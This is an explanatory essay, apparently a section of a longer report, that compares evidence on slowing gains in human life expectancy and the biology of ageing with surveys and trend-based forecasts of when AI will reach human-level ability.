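*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) tracks life expectancy from 1992 to 2019 in 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people. Until the mid-2000s, life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–2019, the annual gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days. The worst-off tenth of regions slowed most, from 129 days a year in the 1990s to 59 in the 2010s for men, and from 94 to 39 for women. This is evidence against a biological ceiling, which should have slowed the regions with the longest lives first.

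Bonnet and colleagues conclude that life expectancy has not yet reached its limits, because gains in the leading regions were "remarkably stable". That description is a little generous, since the yearly gain in the top tenth of regions fell from 90 days to 77 for men and from 60 to 44 for women. The top tenth also changes from year to year. The regions that led in the 1990s have slowed down, and others have overtaken them. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd place to first for men between 2005 and 2019, which may partly reflect who can afford to live there.

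The ages at which progress slowed are better evidence against a ceiling. The table shows the average yearly fall in the chance of dying within each age range.

| Ages | Men, 1992–99 | Men, 2010–19 | Women, 1992–99 | Women, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 54 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 55 to 74 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 75 to 84 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Progress slowed sharply between ages 55 and 74 but hardly changed between 75 and 84, where a limit set by ageing ought to have more effect. Bonnet and colleagues suggest more ordinary reasons, such as the late spread of smoking among women in western Germany and, more generally, drinking, poor diet and inactivity.

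Differences between countries also count against a common ceiling. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* (Steel, Bauer-Staeb and colleagues, 2025) reports that life expectancy in 16 European countries and the four UK nations rose by 0.23 years annually between 1990 and 2011 and by 0.15 between 2011 and 2019. Norway's gains rose slightly while England's fell from 0.25 to 0.07, though people in the two countries presumably age in the same way. Steel and colleagues trace most of the slowdown to heart disease and strokes, which had been declining quickly and then declined more slowly.

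So better public health could probably restore some of the lost progress, but that would only bring back gains of two or three months a year.

### People born between 1939 and 2000

Period life expectancy can mislead because it combines the death rates of people born decades apart. Cohort life expectancy is the average lifespan of people born in a single year. It describes real lives, but nobody can know it exactly until nearly all of those people have died.

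Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Anyone alive today who hopes to be a-mortal in 2050 probably belongs to one of these cohorts or a slightly younger one. The youngest cohort in the study will turn 50 that year.

For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. If this had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six of the study's forecasting methods show a slower rise for people born after 1938, of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year. None of the cohorts is forecast to reach an average of 100.

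Forecasts of this kind have often been too pessimistic, so the researchers tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they already knew. The most accurate method was wrong by about four months on average, far too little to account for the slowdown it predicts. The least accurate underestimated lifespans by 2.4 years, which would account for 79% of the difference between its forecast and the old trend, so the exact size of the slowdown is uncertain.

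The main cause of the slowdown, however, has already happened. In Switzerland, which often had the highest life expectancy, the average gain fell from 0.52 to 0.20 years per birth year. Smaller improvements in survival below age five explain 54% of the difference, and those below age 20 explain 70%. Everyone in the study was born at least 20 years ago, so the deaths below that age are recorded rather than forecast.

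The researchers also estimated that if mortality fell twice as fast as they predict, the Swiss gain would be 0.32 years, still well below the earlier pace. Even large improvements in old-age survival would not replace the gains from child survival, which rich countries can only make once.

These results are weaker evidence against a-mortality than they first appear. People over 60 contributed 0.11 years to the Swiss gain in the earlier period and 0.09 in the later one, so progress against death in old age was slow throughout but did not collapse. Doubling the speed at which mortality falls is also a modest test, since escape velocity needs at least four times the fastest rate in the European table. Andrade and colleagues say that their study is not evidence for or against a biological limit, and that medical breakthroughs could make the forecasts wrong.

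### How far medicine is from escape velocity

Measured yearly gains in life expectancy are mostly smaller than Kurzweil's figures. His latest figure is about five months, according to Business Today. He gave four months in an earlier interview, quoted in Xataka On's *Humans Are Living Longer and Longer*.

| Population | Months gained per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country, people born 1900–1938 | 5.5 | Andrade and colleagues |
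| Leading country, people born 1939–2000 (forecast) | 2.6 to 3.5 | Andrade and colleagues |
| Longest-lived populations, 1990–2019 | 2.7 | University of Illinois Chicago |
| European countries, 1990–2011 | 2.8 | Steel and colleagues |
| European countries, 2011–2019 | 1.8 | Steel and colleagues |
| Western European regions, 2018–2019 | 1.8 (men), 1.2 (women) | Bonnet and colleagues |
| Kurzweil's estimate, 2026 | 5 | Business Today |
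| Needed for escape velocity | 12 | By definition |

Five months a year would have been about right for the rise in world life expectancy in the second half of the twentieth century. *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy* (Hum, Verguet and colleagues, 2015) estimates that the worldwide gain slowed from 5.9 months a year to 4.0 between 1950 and 2010. But a large part of such gains came from fewer children dying, which does not help a 60-year-old. The German trend of 14 to 21 years per century, or about two months a year, is closer to what an adult in a rich country gains.

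The yearly fall in mortality is a better measure for adults, and de Grey's threshold for it is about 10%. In the European regions, the fastest fall in the 2010s was 2.4%, for men between 35 and 54, and the slowest was 0.7%, for women between 55 and 74. To reach the threshold, the fastest would have to be about four times as large and the slowest about fourteen times. Getting from a typical 1.5% today to 10% by 2050 would require the yearly fall to double about every nine years, and in these regions it did not double at any age in almost three decades.

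### The biological argument

Demography shows how quickly people are dying but not why they age, or what a treatment would have to change. In *Can humans live forever?* (Scientific American, 2026), the molecular biologist Venki Ramakrishnan, who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, explains each species' lifespan as an evolved compromise in how animals divide limited resources between growing, reproducing and maintaining their bodies. A mouse will probably starve or meet a predator before it is old, so genes for a durable body would do it little good. Whales have few predators and reproduce late, so they benefit more from maintaining their bodies. Birds and bats live much longer than other animals of their size because they can fly away from danger and look for food over a wide area.

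Some genes help an animal when it is young but harm it when it is old, an effect biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy. A gene that prevents cancer in youth may contribute to ageing later. Natural selection keeps such a gene because its benefits come while the animal is still reproducing.

Ramakrishnan concludes that each species has a maximum natural lifespan, which is distinct from life expectancy. Human life expectancy has roughly doubled in 150 years, but some people lived to great ages long before that. Michelangelo, for example, almost reached 90. The longest documented life is Jeanne Calment's. She died in France in 1997 at 122, and nobody since has lived past 120.

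Such records are rare because death rates among very old people are so high. Minuto Uno's *El dato sobre la longevidad que sorprende a la ciencia* gives Ramakrishnan's figures for the chance of dying within a year: about 1% at 60, 6% at 80 and 50% at 108. Even if the risk then stopped rising, only one 108-year-old in about 16,000 would reach 122, and one in about four trillion would reach 150. A treatment that froze people's risk at 108 would therefore barely help them. It would have to act decades earlier or reverse much of their ageing.

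Other researchers put the natural limit somewhat higher. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies the biology of ageing, says in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* that without treatments for ageing, individuals seem to reach at most 120 or 130, and that the average for a population can probably get close to 100. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* cites an estimate of 120 to 150 years, based on the age at which blood markers would show that the body could no longer support itself even in ideal conditions.

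In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (2021), the cancer researcher Mikhail Blagosklonny rejected the idea of a fixed limit. He accepted that the maximum was not rising in people, but noted that drugs, diets and genetic changes raise it in animals, and that doctors had not yet used such treatments to slow ageing in humans. He also thought the oldest people die sooner than they need to because doctors neither diagnose nor treat their illnesses thoroughly, and then write "old age" on the death certificate. If he is right, Calment's record shows how long a person can live without treatment for ageing, but is little evidence of how long a treated person could live.

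Ramakrishnan does not think the limit is absolute either. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that no physical or chemical law stops people from living past 110, since some whales and sharks live for several hundred years. To live that long, people would have to alter ageing itself. He would not be surprised if treatments let more people live into their nineties, but he thinks doubling the human lifespan would take major breakthroughs.

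His evolutionary argument does not rule out de Grey's repairs. If the body maintains itself badly because better maintenance never gave an evolutionary advantage, doctors might still be able to provide that maintenance. The trade-offs matter more for treatments that change how cells behave. A treatment that makes old cells grow like young ones may switch off a protection against cancer. HotNews.ro's *„Rezultatele pe animale au fost spectaculoase.” Întinerirea celulelor*, which summarises Ramakrishnan's article, lists tumours among the risks of the experimental methods. Ageing processes also affect one another, so correcting one does not necessarily stop the rest.

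### What researchers mean by ageing

Biologists have not agreed on what a treatment for ageing would need to target. *Applying deductive reasoning and the principles of particle physics to aging research* (2021) reports no consensus on whether ageing is programmed, what its main mechanisms are, when it begins or how it relates to the accumulation of damage. *Open problems in ageing science* (2025) counted the articles on each unsolved question in the field and found 10,808 on "Why do we age?" Its leading questions also include whether any fundamental ageing processes exist.

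Experts on clinical trials agree on somewhat more. *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* combined focus groups with a survey, mostly of people with clinical training. 90% of participants agreed that ageing is fundamentally biological, and 87% agreed that a treatment could target its biology. But one participant pointed out that researchers cannot agree on how to measure ageing until they agree on what it means.

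De Grey would answer that doctors can remove damage without settling any of this. That may be true in the laboratory, but a company seeking approval for an anti-ageing drug has to choose a measure that a regulator will accept.

### What treatments have done in people

No one has yet shown that any treatment slows or reverses ageing as a whole in people. Calorie restriction, the best-studied candidate, lengthens life in many animals. The main human trial, CALERIE, randomly assigned healthy adults to eat less or to eat as usual for two years. That is long enough to measure changes in weight, blood pressure or blood chemistry, but too short to find out whether people live longer. According to HotNews.ro, nobody has shown that calorie restriction lengthens human life, and severe restriction can make people sensitive to cold and slow wound healing.

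Drugs might bring some of the benefits without the hunger. Rapamycin lengthens life in mice, including the LEV Foundation's, but Minuto Uno reports that its effects on the immune system make it hard to use in healthy people. Ramakrishnan is also cautious about metformin, a common diabetes drug, and GLP-1 agonists, the newer weight-loss drugs. Both may prevent particular diseases in some patients, but that is much easier to show than an effect on ageing.

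Partial reprogramming is more ambitious, because it is meant to make old cells younger. It reached a human trial in April 2026, when an ophthalmologist in Glendale, California, injected a treatment called ER-100 into the left eye of a man with advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The biologist David Sinclair, who helped invent the treatment, was watching (Max, 2026, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, National Geographic).

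An eye is a sensible place to begin because doctors can see into it and test it easily, and a treatment injected there mostly stays there. If the man's sight improved, it would be the first sign that reprogramming can restore a damaged human tissue. It would not show that doctors could safely do the same to the heart, the brain and every other organ, where even a small risk of cancer per cell would add up. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a bioethics paper co-written by the cancer cell biologist A. M. Shorrocks, expresses doubt that reprogramming could ever let people live as long as they like. It argues that the body is too integrated for doctors to stop ageing without serious side effects, though this is a judgement about complexity rather than an experimental result.

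### Whether past trends can rule out new treatments

De Grey called Olshansky's paper "yet another appalling example" of a title that claims more than its article. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, he said the paper gives solid evidence that lifespans will rise by no more than another decade without fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, but no grounds for calling such breakthroughs implausible. Mark Hamalainen of the Longevity Biotech Fellowship, which campaigns for extreme life extension, said the paper correctly assesses what the present approach to medicine can achieve but ignores the possibility of changing that approach.

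Forecasts from past mortality do assume that medicine will keep improving in roughly the way it has, so they cannot account for a treatment that made everyone biologically ten years younger. Such a treatment would immediately cut mortality by as much as a fall of 1.5% a year would over 67 years.

Olshansky and his colleagues accept in the paper that the limits are "not brick walls" and leave room for treatments that target ageing. Olshansky prefers to call them a glass ceiling, and wants more research on slowing ageing, mainly so that people stay healthy for longer. The team replies to critics that nobody can measure the effect of treatments that do not exist. Governments and insurers have to plan for real populations, and Olshansky told the University of Illinois Chicago that it is "profoundly bad advice" to assume most people will live to 100.

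This is a good reason for a pension fund to ignore de Grey, but it does not show how likely a breakthrough is. The 2024 paper's title covers the whole century, but thirty years of death records cannot support a confident forecast for the 2090s. The records are more informative about 2050, because the treatments would have to exist, pass trials and start working within 24 years.

National averages are also a weak test of Harari's sentence, which is only about "some humans", because a few thousand rich patients could stop ageing without changing any country's life expectancy. So far, though, rich people have lived longer than poor people but still to ordinary ages. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that in 2014 the richest 1% of Americans had a life expectancy of 89 for women and 87 for men. The figure for men was almost 15 years higher than for the poorest 1%, but many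 people of modest means also reach that age.

The biologist Steven Austad is more hopeful than Olshansky, and bet him in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Austad calls the 2024 paper compelling about the recent past but says it doesn't affect the bet, because both men agreed when they made it that he could win only through a breakthrough in the biology of ageing. He thinks that breakthrough would probably have to come by the middle of the century. So even by his estimate, the first effective treatment might not arrive until around 2050, the year by which the scholars Harari mentions expect some people to be a-mortal already.

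## What surveys of AI researchers and forecasters say

Whether AI could bring forward the breakthrough Austad hopes for depends partly on when machines overtake human researchers. In a large survey in December 2024, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding date for every occupation was 2098, although the two milestones sound equivalent. Other groups of forecasters give dates from 2033 to the late 2050s, but they use other definitions of the milestone.

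### Surveys of researchers from 2012 to 2024

People have polled AI researchers about human-level machines since at least 1972. The oldest survey that still comes up often is *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. The typical respondent gave even odds that machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2040–2050, and 90% odds by 2075. Seventy-two of the replies came from people at AGI conferences, who presumably chose the subject because they thought it achievable, and only 29 came from the hundred most cited authors in AI.

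AI Impacts has run its survey four times with almost identical questions, so the results show how opinion has changed. In 2016 and 2022 it invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded many of the questions, so the 2019 survey does not belong in the series.

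The fourth edition came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered it. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table combines them with earlier results from Grace and colleagues. HLMI covers every task and full automation every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Difference |
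|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The larger pool of respondents does not explain the change, because researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037.

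AI Impacts also asked what would happen after HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The median chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Amodei's forecast for medicine depends on a roughly tenfold speed-up soon after powerful AI arrives, and the typical researcher seems to expect that speed-up to take considerably longer than he does.

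### Every task and every occupation

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The date for full automation should therefore be no later than the date for HLMI, but in all four surveys it was more than fifty years later.

AI Impacts gave each person only one of the two questions, chosen at random, so no respondent had to notice the contradiction. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation.

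One possible explanation is that some respondents did not take in the instructions. Both questions included instructions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, but respondents may still have thought about how long companies take to replace their workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents were also instructed to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, but they may still have expected people to keep a few jobs such as the priesthood, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests.

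The questions also had different lead-ins. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen. People answering the question about HLMI did none of this, though they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues mention both differences but say they do not know what causes the gap.

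The lead-in about the last occupation seems the more likely cause. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures typical office work. If so, the later date is not obviously the wrong one, because a forecast about *all* jobs should depend on the hardest. But people may also overestimate how hard a job is when they think of it as a whole rather than as a series of tasks.

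Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years by which the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. It gave the other half dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years away, and asked for the probability by each. For HLMI, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance at 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it at 34.

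The answers to the second question are even harder to reconcile. The median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 70 years. But when AI Impacts asked for the chance of full automation within 50 years, the median answer was only 10%. For both answers to describe the same opinion, the probability would have to rise by only 10 percentage points in the first 50 years and then by 40 in the next 20.

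### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts gets its dates by fitting a gamma curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers with different methods to find out how much each step affects the dates.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a person's answers. AI Impacts chooses the curve that minimises the squared error in the probabilities. This treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere, although moving from 94% to 99% is a much bigger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. However, the combined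 forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three answers exactly.

AI Impacts then combines the curves by taking the average probability for each year, whereas Adamczewski takes the median. For the early years, most people give low probabilities, but a few give high ones that pull the average up. For the later years, most people are nearly certain, but a few doubters pull the average down. The average therefore spreads the forecast over a longer period, though both methods give a similar 50% date.

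Both methods are also insensitive to how extreme the extreme answers are. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the average only falls to about 5%, although that person is now ten times as doubtful. The geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski could not use it because so many respondents gave probabilities of zero or 100%, or curves that came very close to them, that these answers alone would have determined the result.

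Adamczewski's largest change was to treat the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of the same question and combine them with equal weight.

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, averaged curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, middle of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

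He recalculates the date for full automation as 2110 instead of the published 2116. Combining the questions accounts for almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073, since his other changes make little difference to the 50% date for either question alone.

Adamczewski combines the two sets of answers because readers tend to remember a single number and, if given two, can pick the one they prefer. He looked at 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six gave only the date for HLMI, and the seventh also gave the date for full automation. His complaint about how people use the survey is fair, but the combined date of 2073 is a compromise between two incompatible sets of answers, and he has only moderate confidence in combining them. He would rather people quoted a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

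The 2023 respondents put the chance that machines will surpass people by 2050, Harari's date, at slightly above 50% when the question is about tasks and slightly below 20% when it is about occupations.

Researchers also disagree more than any single date suggests. In the combined analysis, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Most answers about the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100 were close to either zero or 100%.

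### Who chooses to answer

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invites to its surveys do not reply. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that it found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 18,459 worked, and offered each person $50. About 15% responded. In the 2024 edition the rate fell to 10%, with 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

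One commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, was sceptical of any survey with such a low response rate, because researchers who are not worried about AI may have ignored the invitation. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% both among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very capable machines and among everyone else.

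This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people inflated the estimates of risk, but it is less informative about dates. The evidence suggests that the published dates are slightly later than the whole field would give. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expect HLMI sooner. The leading AI companies have also been publishing less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey, so the 2024 sample probably includes too few of their staff. In early 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, the heads of these companies were forecasting AGI within two to five years, although they have an obvious interest in raising money.

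Senior researchers were also less likely to take part. Authors with more than 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are not trained in forecasting, which would be a problem even with a perfectly representative sample. Grace adds that individual predictions vary so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, even if the group as a whole does better.

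### Forecasters from outside the field

Some surveys cover people chosen for their forecasting record rather than their knowledge of AI. 80,000 Hours compares three such groups. All three used roughly the same definition of AGI, which has four conditions, including general robotic abilities.

| Group | Date of forecast | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 33 superforecasters | 2022 | 25% by 2048 |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 2023 | About 28% by 2030 |
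| Metaculus, a public forecasting website | February 2026 | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |

The first two forecasts were made only about a year apart, but they give similar odds for dates 18 years apart. ChatGPT came out between them, and the members of Samotsvety had studied AI much more closely. They may have done so because they already expected AI to matter, and 80,000 Hours suspects the same of the people who forecast AGI on Metaculus.

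The Metaculus date for AGI has moved furthest. In 2020 forecasters there put AGI 50 years away. They then brought the date forward sharply, but pushed it back by two years in the year to February 2026. The definition of AGI makes the date hard to interpret, because an AI could fail it by being clumsy with a robot arm, or meet it and still be unable to do most jobs people do from home.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

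Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters. The experts include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that respondents spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, about three times as long as on an AI Impacts survey, and wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers.

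In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI, as described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To count, a system has to be commercially available and meet two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
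- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

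The experts' 50% for 2050 assumes that the panel will agree this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree by 2100. If *F* is the probability of agreement by a given year, assuming it happens this century, the overall probability is 0.8 × *F*. For 2050, this is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when *F* is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so they give AGI even odds by roughly 2057.

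This date is approximate because it assumes that the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. If it rises faster at first, the date is a little earlier. The 80% and the three dates are also the median answers to separate questions, so possibly nobody on the panel holds that exact combination of views. The median of the experts' own overall forecasts could be several years earlier or later.

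By most criteria, the panel's AGI is easier to build than HLMI. It does not have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and can cost five times as much as a person. Yet the experts expect it about 15 years later than the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey expect HLMI. This may be partly because the AGI has to be on sale and the panel has to recognise it, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible. But such a late date for an easier target suggests that who is asked and how the question is put can matter more than the definition.

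### Asking the panel about itself

The institute wants to reward forecasters for accuracy, but there is no objective test for AGI, so it uses its own panel as the judge. Critics have objected to this method since an earlier round, when the institute gave panellists three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, and asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The institute then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

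*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, illustrates the mistake by asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not should answer about 100%, and someone who thinks it is slightly less likely than not should answer about 0%, even though both put the probability of an eruption near 50%. The blogger titotal made the same argument at length in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

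A researcher at the institute replied that judging a forecast by a group's opinion is an established method, and that it lets the institute reward good answers to questions it could not otherwise score. The researcher agreed that the report should have made the method clearer. In December 2025 the institute changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress.

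The AGI question avoids this mistake because the experts give the probability that a majority will agree, rather than the size of the vote. Their answers are still beliefs about what other people will believe. Panellists disagree even about the present. The critic considered the slow scenario nearly AGI, while the institute's researcher said some panellists thought AI had already reached it. Given these differences, a majority might take years to recognise an AI that met the definition, in which case the experts expect the system itself somewhat before 2057. The majority could also vote too early, if an impressive system persuaded them before it had met every condition.

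### How old the answers are

AI Impacts' respondents, Samotsvety and the Metaculus forecasters have each dated human-level AI more than once, and all three now expect it sooner than they used to, although the Metaculus date has recently moved slightly later. The 2022 superforecasters and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have each given only one set of dates for AGI, so they show no trend. Every group sees more than a remote chance of this kind of AI before 2050, but they agree on little else.

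Most of the answers are also old for a fast-moving subject. By December 2026, the newest AI Impacts answers were two years old, and the answers behind the widely quoted date of 2047 were more than three years old. The panel's answers about AGI were seven months old, and the institute does not seem to have asked the question again.

The panel's opinions were changing before then. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the institute asked the same people twice how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some of their short-range forecasts were out of date almost immediately. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before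 the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress even more than AI experts had.

In a small, more recent poll, run from 1 to 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones they were not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. About two thirds therefore thought that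 AGI already existed or would exist by 2031. Only 5.9% thought that superintelligence already existed.

The poll is too small to replace the larger surveys, and its definition of AGI is much easier to meet than the definition of HLMI. Its respondents also do not seem to share one idea of AGI, since 52.4% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

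## Forecasts that extrapolate from measured AI progress

Some forecasters measure how fast AI is improving, decide what level of ability would count as the milestone, and calculate when the trend will reach it. In November 2026 the best-known group to do this, the AI Futures Project, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed its development. Three months earlier, the member of the group who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

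### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most influential early forecast of this kind in 2020. Like Kurzweil, she compared computers with brains, but she estimated the computation needed to train an AI as well as to run it. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

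Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so Cotra used several possible figures from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation done by all nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Estimates for training a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain fell in between. She weighted each anchor and estimated when a company could afford that much computation, allowing for cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets. Her median estimate was about 2050.

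The anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the date depended heavily on the weights Cotra chose by her own judgement. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI good enough to automate AI research would be sufficient. She now works at METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI systems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her saying in November that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing where that evidence leads if taken at face value, not giving a new median.

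### METR's time horizon

Since 2025 most forecasters have directly measured what AI can do instead of comparing it with brains. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert takes. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) describes the first version, for which METR timed experts on 170 tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, then gave the tasks to 13 models released between 2019 and 2025.

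Ordinary tests can't measure a long trend, because models soon get nearly everything right and scores on the next test aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem by combining three sets of tasks. The easiest tasks were single steps that take a software developer one to 30 seconds, and the hardest could take an expert eight hours.

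For each model, METR fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, could not do any task that took a person more than a minute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Over this period the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR calculated that if this continued, the horizon would reach a month of human work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

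Progress then sped up. Nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The average doubling time between the two models was just under four months. In 2026 METR revised its task set, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, the doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half, so the horizon was growing about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

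Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined. The best explanation it tested was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models were better from the start and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other curves fitted the data almost as well, so it is uncertain how fast progress will be.

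A forecaster therefore has to choose between the long trend and the recent one. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. They can multiply this amount quickly only while it is a small part of the budget.

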